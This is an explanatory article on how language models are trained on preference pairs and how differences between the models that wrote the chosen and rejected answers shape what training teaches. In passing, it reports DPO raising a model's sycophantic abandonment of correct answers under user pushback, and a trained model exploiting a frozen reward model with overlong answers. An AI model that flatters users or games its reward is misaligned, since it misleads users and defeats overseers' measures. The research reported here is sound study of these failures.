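# Preference pairs written by different models: how the source of chosen and rejected answers shapes what a model learns

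## Preference pairs and how models are trained on them

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, a chosen one labelled as better and a rejected one labelled as worse. Developers train language models on many such pairs, often hundreds of thousands, to make the models' answers more like the chosen ones. People once supplied most of the labels, but language models now commonly write and label the answers. Very often, one model writes the chosen answer and a different model writes the rejected one.

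A prompt might ask when a train arrives if it leaves at 14:50 and the journey takes 2 hours and 35 minutes. A large model answers with a friendly opening line, three bullet points (departure at 14:50; 16:50 after two hours; 17:25 after another 35 minutes), and the result in bold. A small model answers in one plain sentence that the train arrives at 17:15. The large model's answer becomes the chosen one, and rightly, because 17:25 is correct.

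A learner that has only the two texts and the label could tell them apart by correctness, but also by length, bullets, bold type, visible working or the friendly opening. Each model also has habits of vocabulary, punctuation and word order that a statistical learner could detect even if a human reader might miss them. All of these features predict the same winner, and they would mostly still do so in a thousand more pairs from the same two models.

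### Turning labels into scores

A language model first learns to predict text from a large corpus. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the training that follows into three kinds. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate given answers word by word. Preference training uses pairs of chosen and rejected answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the model attempt tasks whose results a program can check. Preference training usually starts from a model that has already been through SFT. The trained model, which papers often call the policy or the student, is the one whose behaviour the pairs are meant to change. The reference model is a frozen copy of it, made when preference training begins, that developers use to measure how far the trained model has drifted.

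The labels usually come from a judge, which is a person or model that compares or scores answers. Comparing answers is easier than scoring or writing them. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater may confidently pick the better of two answers without knowing whether one deserves 7.3 or 8.1, and without being able to write an ideal answer. Some datasets use no judge and mark the larger model's answer as chosen.

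A reward model converts these labels into scores. It is typically a language model with one small layer added, which turns the model's internal state at the end of an answer into a single number, r. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here a and b are two answers to the same prompt, r(a) and r(b) are their scores, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a wide gap gives a probability near 0 or 1. Training looks for scores that make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means making this loss small on average over the dataset:

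loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the 17:25 answer a score of 2.0 and the 17:15 answer a score of 0.5. The gap is 1.5, the probability that the correct answer wins is 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. With the two scores swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70. In both cases, training pushes the correct answer's score up relative to the other, with a strength equal to the probability that the reward model gives to the wrong answer winning. That probability is 0.18 in the original case and 0.82 after the swap.

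The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding ten to both changes nothing, so a score has no absolute meaning, and the loss provides no training signal about what the two answers have in common.

### Direct preference optimization

In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the trained model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the trained model close to the reference model. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the trained model's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities.

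Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to drop the separate reward model. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the trained model gives to answer y on prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) for the probability under the reference model. For any reward r, the model that best balances reward against the penalty has a known form:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

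It is the reference model with its probabilities tilted towards high-reward answers, and Z(x) is the constant that makes them sum to one. Z(x) is far too expensive to compute, because it runs over every possible answer. But the equation also works backwards. Solved for the reward, it reads r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The awkward term depends on the prompt and not on the answer, so it is the same for both members of a pair and disappears when Bradley–Terry subtracts one score from the other. What remains is the DPO loss:

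loss = −log σ( β log[π(chosen|x)/π_ref(chosen|x)] − β log[π(rejected|x)/π_ref(rejected|x)] )

This is the reward-model loss with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the score. Rafailov and colleagues call that quantity the implicit reward. An answer's implicit reward is positive if the trained model assigns it a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative if it assigns a lower one.

For example, suppose β is 0.1 and, at the start of training, the long train answer has a log-probability of −60 and the short one −20 (a long answer multiplies together more word probabilities, so its total is lower). The trained model and the reference model are identical at this point, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss is 0.69 on every pair. After some training, the log-probabilities are −55 and −25. The implicit rewards are then 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5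 for the rejected one, so the gap is 1.0 and the loss has fallen to 0.31. The loss falls even though the trained model is still far more likely to produce that exact short answer than that exact long one, because DPO measures only the change from the reference model.

One gradient step on a pair raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected answer. Both changes are scaled by β and by the probability that the implicit reward currently assigns to the wrong order. That probability is 0.5 at the start, 0.27 in the example, and close to 1 on a pair where the trained model has moved far in the wrong direction. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

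The combined result of many such steps is less simple, because every pair changes the same parameters. Lambert notes that the probabilities of both answers often fall, with the rejected answer's falling further. The loss allows this because it rewards only a wider gap between the two. The lost probability has to go to answers outside the pair.

SFT has no rejected answer, so it has no gap to widen. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) showed how much this matters in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* by counting the bold section headings in a model's answers. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, averaged 5.9 headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, closer to the training examples. DPO with three-heading answers chosen over two-heading answers raised it to 81.1, far beyond anything in the data. When both answers had three headings, the average barely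 changed after DPO, at 6.1.

### Who wrote the answers

In the original outline of DPO, the reference model writes both answers in a pair and people then label them, so authorship cannot predict the label. Developers build most current datasets differently. Lambert describes the usual practice as a strong model rating the outputs of various other models. Developers also trained Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, on pairs in which Qwen 3 32B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen 3 0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of its size, wrote every rejected one.

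Researchers use two terms from reinforcement learning to describe where training data comes from. On-policy data consists of answers sampled from the current version of the model being trained, and off-policy data is everything else. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) count human demonstrations, other models' outputs and even replayed answers from earlier versions of the trained model as off-policy. By this definition, a fixed dataset sampled from the reference model is on-policy only for the first training step, though it stays close to on-policy for a while.

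Whether the answers in a pair are on-policy is separate from whether they have the same author. Two samples from one outside model are both off-policy but share an author. When a pair combines the trained model's own answer with a larger model's, only one answer is on-policy, and authorship may well reveal which answer is labeled as chosen.

### Quality difference and source difference

The source of an answer is the model or person that wrote it, and the same model with a different prompt counts as a different source. The quality difference of a pair is the set of ways in which the chosen answer is better for the intended purpose. The source difference is every systematic difference between the two sources' answers, whether or not it affects quality. The two overlap. For example, a large model's better arithmetic is part of both. A source cue is a feature that reveals the source but is irrelevant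 to quality, such as frequent bold type.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, similarly distinguish features a model should learn to prefer (correctness, safety, helpfulness) from spurious features to which it should stay indifferent (formatting, length, style markers). The distinction is not always easy to make. In an example from Zhao, raters prefer detailed answers because the terse ones leave out important qualifications, so length is evidence of quality in those pairs. A reward model may then learn to score length itself, and a model trained against it pads its answers, so length no longer indicates quality.

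When the label can be predicted from both quality and authorship, training may pick up either one. A reward model's reliance on the wrong one is usually called shortcut learning, which *DynaCF* (2026) describes as reliance on correlations that predict well in the training data but do not fit the intended task. This can affect more than formatting. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user pushes back. For Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model after SFT, the rate was about 12%. DPO on the Qwen pairs raised it to 35%, and DPO on the same pairs with the labels reversed cut it to 0.6%. The larger Qwen model gives up correct answers far more often than the smaller one, but an audit of the dataset found no examples of this behaviour.

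Counting how often the reward model scores the chosen answer higher on pairs held back from training cannot settle the question if those pairs come from the same sources as the training pairs. Suppose a reward model scores answers on only two features, adding q points if an answer is correct and s points if it has bullets. On pairs like the train example, the chosen answer has both features and the rejected answer has neither, so the gap between their scores is q + s, and the loss depends only on that sum.

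| Points for correctness (q) | Points for bullets (s) | P(correct, bulleted answer beats wrong, plain one) | P(correct, plain answer beats wrong, bulleted one) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

All three reward models have the same loss and a perfect score on held-out pairs like those in the training data. They differ only on pairs where a plain answer is right and a bulleted one is wrong, and the dataset has no such pairs. Starting from q = s = 0, gradient descent would move both numbers by equal amounts and split the credit evenly between them. A real network need not split it evenly.

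Real sources are less consistent than this, which can make the problem worse. Suppose the large model is right on 80% of prompts and the small one on 40%, independently of each other, and the dataset always marks the large model's answer as chosen. A reward model that detected correctness perfectly, and guessed when both answers were right or both were wrong, would agree with 70% of the labels. A reward model that detected only the large model's style would agree with all of them, so it would score higher on held-out pairs despite being unable to check the arithmetic.

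Curci and colleagues trained models on a dataset of answers from many sources, labelled by a judge, and on single-pair versions, in which one model wrote every chosen answer and another wrote every rejected one. Training accuracy, the share of pairs that the implicit reward put in the right order, differed by about 27% between the two kinds of data and was higher for the single-pair versions. Yet a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gained an average of 4.8 points across four benchmarks from the many-source data and lost 0.14 points from the single-pair data. Part of the accuracy gap may arise because a judge's labels are noisy, while a rule that always favours the larger model is perfectly regular and so easier to predict.

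## Choosing which models write the two answers

A developer chooses who writes the answers in a preference dataset before anyone labels them, and this choice largely determines how well authorship predicts the label. Open datasets mostly use one of six methods. The table illustrates each method with invented answers to the train question, whose correct answer is 17:25.

| Method | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | What sets the label | What differs besides correctness |
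|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples from one model | One sample, ending in 17:25 | Another sample, ending in 17:15 | A judge or an answer key | Chance variation, plus the judge's tastes |
| Pooled data | 17:25, from the top-scoring of four models | 17:15, from one of the other three | A judge's scores | The habits of two models, usually a different two on each prompt |
| Stronger model over weaker | Large model: bullets, bold 17:25 | Small model: one plain sentence, 17:15 | Authorship | Every habit that separates the two models |
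| Reference over a model's answer | The dataset's stored solution, 17:25 | A model's own attempt, 17:15 | Authorship | Every habit that separates the dataset from the model |
| One model, two prompts | Reply to a request for a careful answer, 17:25 | Reply to a request for a careless answer, 17:15 | The prompt | Tone, length and effort that the two wordings bring out |
| Answer over an edited copy | "It arrives at 17:25." | "It arrives at 17:15." | The edit | Almost nothing |

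### Several samples from one model

The developer samples several answers to a prompt from one model, has a judge compare them, and pairs a preferred answer with a less preferred one. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when the judge is a language model and reinforcement learning follows. Because the same model wrote both answers, the source of an answer doesn't predict its label. Style can still predict the label, for example if the judge prefers long answers, but that bias comes from the judge rather than from differences between models.

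Two samples from one model are often about equally good. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who wants help ruining someone's reputation. Both sampled answers went along with the request, yet the judge gave one of them a 58% chance of being better. About 60% of the pairs the judge labelled had an even narrower margin, so many of the labels were close to guesses.

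A small judge makes this worse. In *Just Say What You Want* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored its own answers to about 60,000 prompts and gave roughly 80% of them 4 out of 5. If the scores of two answers to the same prompt were independent, at least 64% of pairs would be tied and therefore useless.

Using questions with an answer key avoids this problem. Wei, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Video Understanding Reward Modeling*, built 35,000 pairs this way from questions about videos. They sampled four answers per question from each of two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, one of which was trained to reason at length before answering. A small model extracted each final answer and compared it with the key. The researchers used correct answers as chosen and wrong ones as rejected, and dropped questions where the samples were all correct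 or all wrong. They also dropped answers whose reasoning did not support their conclusion, and pairs in which the two answers differed greatly in length.

For a separate benchmark, Wei and colleagues set the length limit at 25%. The chosen and rejected answers averaged 1,143 and 1,159 words, so length could hardly predict the label. In the training data, authorship might still predict it, because the version that reasons at length would write more of the chosen answers if it were right more often. Pairing only answers from the same version would prevent this.

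The method requires generating several answers per prompt and judging them. It works best on prompts the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, and it produces no useful pairs when every answer is equally good.

### Pooled answers from many models

Pooling keeps the judge but takes the answers from many models, so that they differ more. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used 63,967 prompts and a pool of 17 models, from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. For each prompt, it drew four models at random and gave each a randomly selected principle to follow, which varied the answers further. GPT-4 then read the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written reason for every score.

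Cui and colleagues chose the pool partly to guard against source cues. They included several sizes of the same model family, such as the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models, which write in a similar style but differ in ability, so an answer in that style could win on one prompt and lose on the next. Knowing which model wrote each answer does little to predict the label when the two models are similar in strength, but it still predicts the label almost perfectly when GPT-4 is paired with a much weaker model. GPT-4 also judged the answers, including its own, so any preference for text like its own would have strengthened the link between its habits and the label.

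UltraFeedback is now mainly of historical interest, because its pool of models dates from 2023. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes an updated version of the recipe, with newer models in the pool and GPT-4o as the judge. For some prompts, one of the answers came from the model being trained, after SFT. The chosen answer had the highest average score over the four aspects, and the rejected answer was picked at random from those with lower averages. The final datasets had 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

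The experiments in *Tulu 3* suggest where money is well spent on such a dataset:

- Five different judges labelled the same 10,000 prompts, and the models trained on their labels averaged between 56.6 and 57.3 on a set of benchmarks. The cheaper judges cost little in quality.
- Forming more pairs from UltraFeedback's existing answers raised the count from 64,000 to 383,000 without improving the average result. New prompts did help.
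- Regenerating the answers to three older datasets with the newer pool, and relabelling them, produced better models than the original pairs did.

An answer could score highly with the judge and still be wrong. One part of the dataset added precise constraints to prompts, such as a required format, which a program could check. Of more than 66,000 extra pairs of this type, only about 26,000 had a chosen answer that met its constraints. In the other pairs, the chosen answer was only the best of a bad set, according to the judge. Adding the verified pairs raised the score on a constraint-following benchmark by only one point, so a chosen answer may be useful even if it is wrong, as long as it is better than the rejected one.

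Pooling adds the expense of labelling. Geng and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o labelling for the 8-billion-parameter version cost about $10,000, or just under four cents per prompt. This is in addition to the cost of generating answers with models as large as 70 billion parameters. Pooling is a reasonable choice for broad conversational data, where there is no answer key and models differ in which prompts they handle well.

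### A stronger model over a weaker one

A developer can avoid paying for a judge by having a strong model and a weak model answer every prompt, then labeling all the strong model's answers as chosen. GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the chosen answers in Intel's Orca pairs, a widely used early example. Baselight's *Intel Orca Dialogue Pairs* lists Llama-2-13B-Chat as the model that wrote the rejected answers.

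*Clean an existing preference dataset*, a tutorial from Argilla, which makes data-labelling tools, tested the assumption behind those labels. Argilla shuffled the answers in each of the 12,859 pairs and had GPT-4 Turbo score both. The Llama answer scored higher in about 2,000 pairs (16%), and the two answers tied in about 4,000 (31%). GPT-4 Turbo therefore agreed with the original label in only a little over half of the pairs. It belongs to the same family as the models that wrote the chosen answers, so any favouritism would have made the counts of Llama wins and ties too low.

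Ties matter as much as reversals here, because when two answers are equally good, a label that always favours the GPT answer can teach a model only what GPT answers look like. GPT-4 Turbo judged the two answers equally good in nearly a third of the dataset. In another sixth, it judged the GPT answer worse, so the label favoured the weaker answer.

Argilla corrected the reversed pairs and removed the ties. It says the remaining 5,922 pairs trained a better model than the full set. The clean-up also removed chosen answers that scored below 8 and questions that overlapped with a mathematics dataset, so we cannot tell from the improvement how much harm the wrong labels alone had done.

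Unjudged pairs nevertheless returned in the open recipes of 2025, including the Qwen 3 pairs used to train Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3. This design rests on the theory of delta learning, in which a model learns from the gap in quality between the two answers rather than the absolute quality of either. The developer only has to generate two answers per prompt, but has no check on individual pairs. This matters less the wider the gap in ability between the two models.

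### A reference answer over a model's answer

Many SFT datasets contain one good answer per prompt. A developer can turn them into preference data by having a model answer the same prompts and treating its answers as rejected.

Pötzsch, Rossgoderer and colleagues (2026), in *TOUMAII*, did this for tool calls, the structured commands a model uses to operate other software. They started from about 1.5 million recorded conversations in which larger models had used tools successfully. Wherever the recorded model made a call, six small models, most with 3 billion parameters or fewer, received the same conversation and list of tools, and each wrote a response. A program compared each response with the recorded one for format, function name and arguments. The pipeline discarded responses that matched the reference, along with duplicates and calls containing long free text, and kept 4.5 million of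 9.65 million candidate pairs.

Small models' natural mistakes produce some pairs with nearly identical answers. In one, both calls request the price of Bitcoin, but the chosen call uses "usd" and the rejected one uses "USD", which a case-sensitive system would not accept. Other pairs are less reliable. Pötzsch and colleagues acknowledge that a response can differ from the reference and still be valid, and that references can be wrong. In a conversation about the weather in Lisbon, the recorded call used a city name that the forecast tool did not recognise, and a later turn had to correct it to "Lisboa".

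The results show that a difference between the sources of the chosen and rejected answers affected what the model learned. Every chosen answer in the dataset contains a tool call, while up to 75% of the rejected answers from the smallest of the six models contain none. Pötzsch and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Granite model on four separate samples of up to 50,000 pairs. Its accuracy on one group of realistic calls rose from 76.5% to 77.6%, but its accuracy at recognising when no available tool was relevant fell from 76.0% to an average of 67.5%. Overall accuracy fell from 37.8% to 37.0%, though training on an older tool-calling dataset lowered it further, to 36.0%. Pötzsch and colleagues attribute the model's preference for calling a tool over abstaining to the lack of examples in which no call is right.

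#### Repeating the comparison

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPIN, a method that builds preference pairs in repeated rounds. The model being trained answers the prompts of its own SFT dataset. Each pair uses the dataset's answer as the chosen one and the model's answer as the rejected one. The model trained on these pairs then writes the next round's rejected answers and becomes the next reference model.

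The loss is the same as in DPO, with a coefficient λ in place of β, but Chen and colleagues derive it from a different aim, telling the dataset's answers from the model's. Write p_data(y|x) for the probability that the dataset's author would give answer y to prompt x, and π_old for the model at the start of the round. The score that best separates the two is log(p_data/π_old), up to a constant for each prompt. SPIN writes the score as λ log(π_new/π_old), as DPO does. Setting the two equal and solving for the new model gives:

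π_new(y|x) ∝ π_old(y|x) · [p_data(y|x) / π_old(y|x)]^(1/λ)

Suppose the dataset's answers to train questions are right 80% of the time and the model's are right 20% of the time, and ignore everything else about them. With λ = 2, an ideal first round brings the model to 50%, a second to 67% and a third to 74%. The steps shrink as the model approaches 80%. At 80%, the chosen and rejected answers have the same distribution, so no score can separate them on average and training no longer changes the model. A small λ is riskier because the model can overshoot. With λ = 0.5, an ideal first round takes it to 98% and the next takes it back to 20%. Real training does not reach the ideal solution of each round, but Chen and colleagues recommend a larger λ near the end, and *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) examines several ways to reduce SPIN's instability.

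SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16, using 50,000 prompts. The first round added 2.66 points, the second added 1.32, and later rounds added less, much as the theory predicts. SPIN used no judge, yet its results were comparable to those of DPO on about 62,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Chen and colleagues describe the chosen answers as human, but their dataset, UltraChat, consists of dialogues generated with OpenAI models. In practice, the experiment paired a stronger model's answers with a weaker one's, like the Orca pairs, except that the weaker model kept improving.

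Xu and colleagues object that SPIN assumes the model's answer is always worse than the dataset's, which need not be true. The assumption also becomes less likely to hold with each round that improves the model. If the model's answers become better than the dataset's on some prompts, the labels on those prompts train it to prefer the worse answer. Chen and colleagues accept that a fixed dataset limits how good the model can get with this method.

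#### When the source difference is the target

SPIN belongs to a tradition in which it is not a problem if authorship perfectly predicts the label. In adversarial imitation learning, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, one model learns to tell an expert's behaviour from a learner's, and the learner trains to become indistinguishable from the expert. Nobody has to define quality, because if the expert is better in every way that matters, a learner that cannot be distinguished from it must be as good.

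Recent work applies this idea to distillation, which trains a model to reproduce the behaviour of a stronger one, the teacher. The teacher is often a commercial model that supplies text but not token probabilities. According to *SODA* (2026), plain SFT on the teacher's text is still the dominant approach in that situation.

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes the adversarial alternative, called generative adversarial distillation (GAD). The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and the trained models were Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. GAD begins with one pass of SFT on the teacher's answers, while a reward model learns to score those answers above the trained model's. In each later round, the trained model writes new answers, reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring ones more probable, and the reward model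 then trains on the new answers as rejected examples.

The reward model had to be updated continually. When Ye and colleagues froze it, the model being trained began to exploit it after about 300 steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) that no longer resembled the teacher's. With updates, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. An updated reward model is trained on the overlong answers as rejected examples and soon gives them lower scores, whereas a frozen one keeps rewarding length. The evidence is slightly weaker than it looks, because Ye and colleagues also required an acceptable answer length when they chose which saved version of each model to report.

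This is the main difference between adversarial training and a single pass of DPO on stored pairs. In the train example, the reward model might first use the bullets to tell the teacher's answers from the learner's. Once the learner uses bullets too, they no longer predict the label, and the reward model has to rely on another difference, possibly the arithmetic. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) makes the same distinction: feedback must be on the current model's answers, which fixed teacher-written pairs do not guarantee.

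However, nothing in the objective puts arithmetic ahead of bullets. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove that the ideal reward model for such pairs gives the score

r(x,y) = log [ p_teacher(y|x) / π(y|x) ] + c(x)

where c(x) depends only on the prompt. If the teacher answers 17:25 with probability 0.8 and 17:15 with probability 0.2, and the trained model does the reverse, the correct answer scores higher by log 16, or 2.77. Now suppose both are equally accurate but the teacher uses bullets 80% of the time and the trained model 20%. Bullets earn exactly the same 2.77. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. A company that wants a cheap substitute for the teacher may want its formatting as well, while one that wants correct answers has paid for something irrelevant and will also inherit the teacher's errors.

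The argument that quality must follow also depends on training continuing until the learner's answers are indistinguishable from the teacher's. Ma and colleagues repeated GAD with the same teacher answers and found that, in one run, the reward model still picked out the teacher's answer 89% of the time on average. Training ended because it had completed the planned two passes over the data. The learner may have picked up the teacher's easily copied traits but not the harder ones.

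The measured gains are correspondingly modest. Ye and colleagues used GPT-4o to score answers against a reference answer, with 50 meaning parity. On their main test set, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 48.7 to 49.2 with SFT and to 50.8 with GAD. Ma and colleagues repeated the experiment with a Qwen judge and averaged the scores over four test sets. The same model went from 48.1 to 48.2 with SFT and to 48.7 with GAD. It reached 49.9 when half of the reward model's training pairs came from a store of recent rounds. Without that store, the reward model's data no longer includes mistakes that the trained model has stopped making, so those mistakes can return without being penalized.

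Adversarial training takes the most compute of these options, because it runs two models of similar size and samples several answers per prompt at every step. It is also sensitive to how different the two sources are at the start. When Ye and colleagues skipped the trained model's initial SFT, its score fell from 50.8 to 49.7, which they attribute to the reward model separating the two sources too easily. *TAD* (2026), which applies a related method to robot control, starts from a model trained on different demonstrations and similarly cautions that early success at telling the two sources apart must be interpreted in light of how different they were at the start. It also describes a variant called ROPD, which uses the contrast between teacher and learner to write a list of criteria for each prompt, then scores answers against that list. A practical advantage is that a person can read the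 list and delete criteria from it.

### One model under two prompts

The same model can write both answers if it receives different instructions for each. In RLCD, Yang and colleagues made two copies of each prompt and added a short description in brackets, asking for a harmless response in one copy and a harmful response in the other. They labeled the first answer as chosen and the second as rejected, without using a judge. They then trained a reward model on these pairs and used it for reinforcement learning.

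Yang and colleagues want the two prompts to produce answers that differ clearly in the attribute of interest, but to be worded as similarly as possible otherwise, so that the answers differ little in anything else. They suggest giving priority to similar wording when these requirements conflict. Because one model writes both answers, they share its vocabulary and formatting habits, which removes much of the difference that two separate models would introduce. But each prompt still acts as a separate source, and the label always matches the prompt. A prompt that asks for a harmful reply may produce a breezy tone as well as harmful content, and a reward model can learn to judge answers by either.

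Human raters compared RLCD with RLAIF on a scale where the two methods' average ratings add up to nine. With a 7-billion-parameter model writing the data, RLCD led by 5.88 to 3.12 on helpfulness and 5.62 to 3.38 on harmlessness. With a 30-billion-parameter model, its leads shrank to 4.51 to 4.49 on helpfulness and 4.71 to 4.29 on harmlessness. RLCD's two-prompt method thus seems most valuable when the available judge is weak. It needs only two generations per prompt, but the developer must be able to name the desired attribute and the model must be able to act on the request.

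Xu and colleagues controlled the contrast between the two answers by asking for different scores. The chosen answer was always meant to be worth 10 out of 10, while the rejected one was meant to be worth 3 in the first round of training, 5 in the second and 9 in the third, so the pairs became harder as the model improved. Their proof that the chosen answer will be better assumes that the model's idea of a score centres on an answer's true quality. That assumption is open to doubt, because a model asked for a 9 might write an answer that is slightly shorter rather than slightly worse.

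*RLCSD* (2026), a related method, has a model assess an existing answer twice, once with a correct hint and once with a wrong one, and uses the difference as a training signal. For wrong answers, a single wrong hint gave a signal in the wrong direction 51% of the time, because the hint and the answer often contained different mistakes. Averaging over several wrong hints reduced this to under 8%. Preference pairs probably have a similar problem when all the rejected answers come from a single bad prompt, because one prompt represents only one way an answer can be bad.

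### An answer over an edited copy

The last method takes a finished answer and makes it worse in one respect, for example by changing 17:25 to 17:15. The edit determines which answer is worse, so the pair needs no judge, and the two texts share nearly all their wording, length and layout. But the edit can leave other clues that the answer is wrong. If the earlier steps still lead to 17:25, the rejected answer contradicts itself, and a model could learn to spot contradictions without learning to add.

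*Tulu 3* includes 19,890 pairs made by a similar method that edits the prompt instead. Each original prompt contained several constraints and had an answer that met them. GPT-4o rewrote the prompt to relax one constraint, and a response to the new prompt became the rejected answer, since it should break the original instructions. For the train question, the relaxed prompt might drop a requirement that the answer be a single sentence. The rejected answer is a sensible reply to a slightly different request, so it doesn't look artificial the way a damaged text does, but the two answers can differ in more than the one constraint.

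These pairs clearly improved the constraint-following benchmark and barely lowered the overall average. Comparable sets for mathematics and code did not improve their own benchmarks and were left out of the final recipe. Edits take only one or two model calls per pair, but the model learns to avoid only the faults that someone thought to introduce. They suit narrow skills with clear rules better than general helpfulness, where it is hard to say in advance which small change would make an answer worse.

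## What training learns when the two answers have different sources

When one source writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, the loss-minimising score for an answer depends only on how much more likely the chosen source is to write it than the rejected source. This applies when a stronger model's answers are chosen over a weaker model's, when reference answers are paired with a model's attempts, and when one model writes both answers under different prompts.

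### The score that minimises the loss

Write p(y|x) for the probability that the chosen source gives answer y to prompt x, and q(y|x) for the probability that the rejected source does. Suppose the two sources answer independently, and take any two different answers, a and b, to the same prompt. The pair with a chosen and b rejected turns up with probability p(a|x)q(b|x). The same two texts with the labels the other way round turn up with probability p(b|x)q(a|x). So among all the pairs made of these two texts, a is the chosen one in this share of cases:

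share = p(a|x)q(b|x) / [ p(a|x)q(b|x) + p(b|x)q(a|x) ]

Dividing the top and bottom by p(a|x)q(b|x) turns this into a sigmoid:

share = σ( log[p(a|x)/q(a|x)] − log[p(b|x)/q(b|x)] )

The Bradley–Terry loss is smallest when the predicted probability equals the true share. (If a fraction t of the labels favour a and the reward model predicts s, the average loss is −t log s − (1−t) log(1−s), which has its minimum at s = t.) The reward model predicts σ(r(a) − r(b)), so it matches the share on every pair of texts if

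r(x,y) = log p(y|x) − log q(y|x) + c(x)

where c(x) is any constant for the prompt, since it cancels in the subtraction.

In the train example, suppose the large model answers 17:25 with probability 0.8 and 17:15 with probability 0.2, the small model gives these answers with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, and the answers differ in no other way. The correct answer is chosen over the wrong one in 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of pairs, the wrong one is chosen over the correct one in 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%, and the two answers are the same in the rest. The correct answer is therefore chosen in 86% of the pairs whose answers differ, and its best score is log 6, or 1.79, above that of the wrong answer.

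Training rewards correctness here only because the large model, which wrote the chosen answers, is right more often. It doesn't penalize mistakes that both models make equally often, and it penalizes good habits, such as admitting uncertainty, when they are more common in the weaker model's answers.

A reward model trained on such pairs in effect classifies answers by who wrote them. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, use a standard result about classifiers that see one answer at a time and estimate which of two sources wrote it. The best possible estimate is p/(p + q), and its log-odds are log(p/q), the same score as above. Chen and colleagues likewise describe the score in SPIN as a degree of belief that an answer came from the dataset rather than the model.

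### What DPO does with the score

DPO uses β log(π/π_ref) as its score. Setting this equal to log(p/q) plus a constant and solving for the trained model gives

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · [ p(y|x) / q(y|x) ]^(1/β)

The model that minimizes the DPO loss is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by a power of the ratio of that answer's probability under the chosen source to its probability under the rejected source. The SPIN formula is the special case in which the rejected source is the model itself.

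In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove the general formula differently, by setting the derivative of the loss to zero for every possible answer. They stress that the formula holds whether or not people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. This matters little for a fixed pair of sources, because the calculation above shows that independent draws from two sources always produce labels in Bradley–Terry form.

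Pan and colleagues also show that the same model minimises a sum of three Kullback–Leibler divergences:

KL(π ‖ p) − KL(π ‖ q) + β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Training moves the model towards the chosen source and away from the rejected source, and keeps it near the reference model with a strength set by β, without measuring how good either answer is.

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, reach a matching result for the case where the chosen answers come from the reference model itself. This is close to common practice, since developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers first. They turned the formula around to find which rejected source would lead DPO to a desired model π*:

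q(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · [ π_ref(y) / π*(y) ]^β

Won and colleagues checked the theory on artificial data, where each answer was one of a fixed number of classes and they knew every probability. DPO converged to the model the theory predicted. Models trained on the same pairs with four other preference losses ended up further from it.

Language models are a long way from that setting. The formula needs five assumptions:

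- The two sources answer independently once the prompt is fixed. Edited copies break this assumption, because each rejected answer depends on its chosen partner.
- The dataset is unlimited, so that every possible pair of answers appears in its true proportion.
- The trained model is flexible enough to represent the optimum. Chen and colleagues state this condition explicitly for SPIN.
- Training continues until it reaches the lowest possible loss.
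- The sources overlap, meaning that each could have written any answer the other writes.

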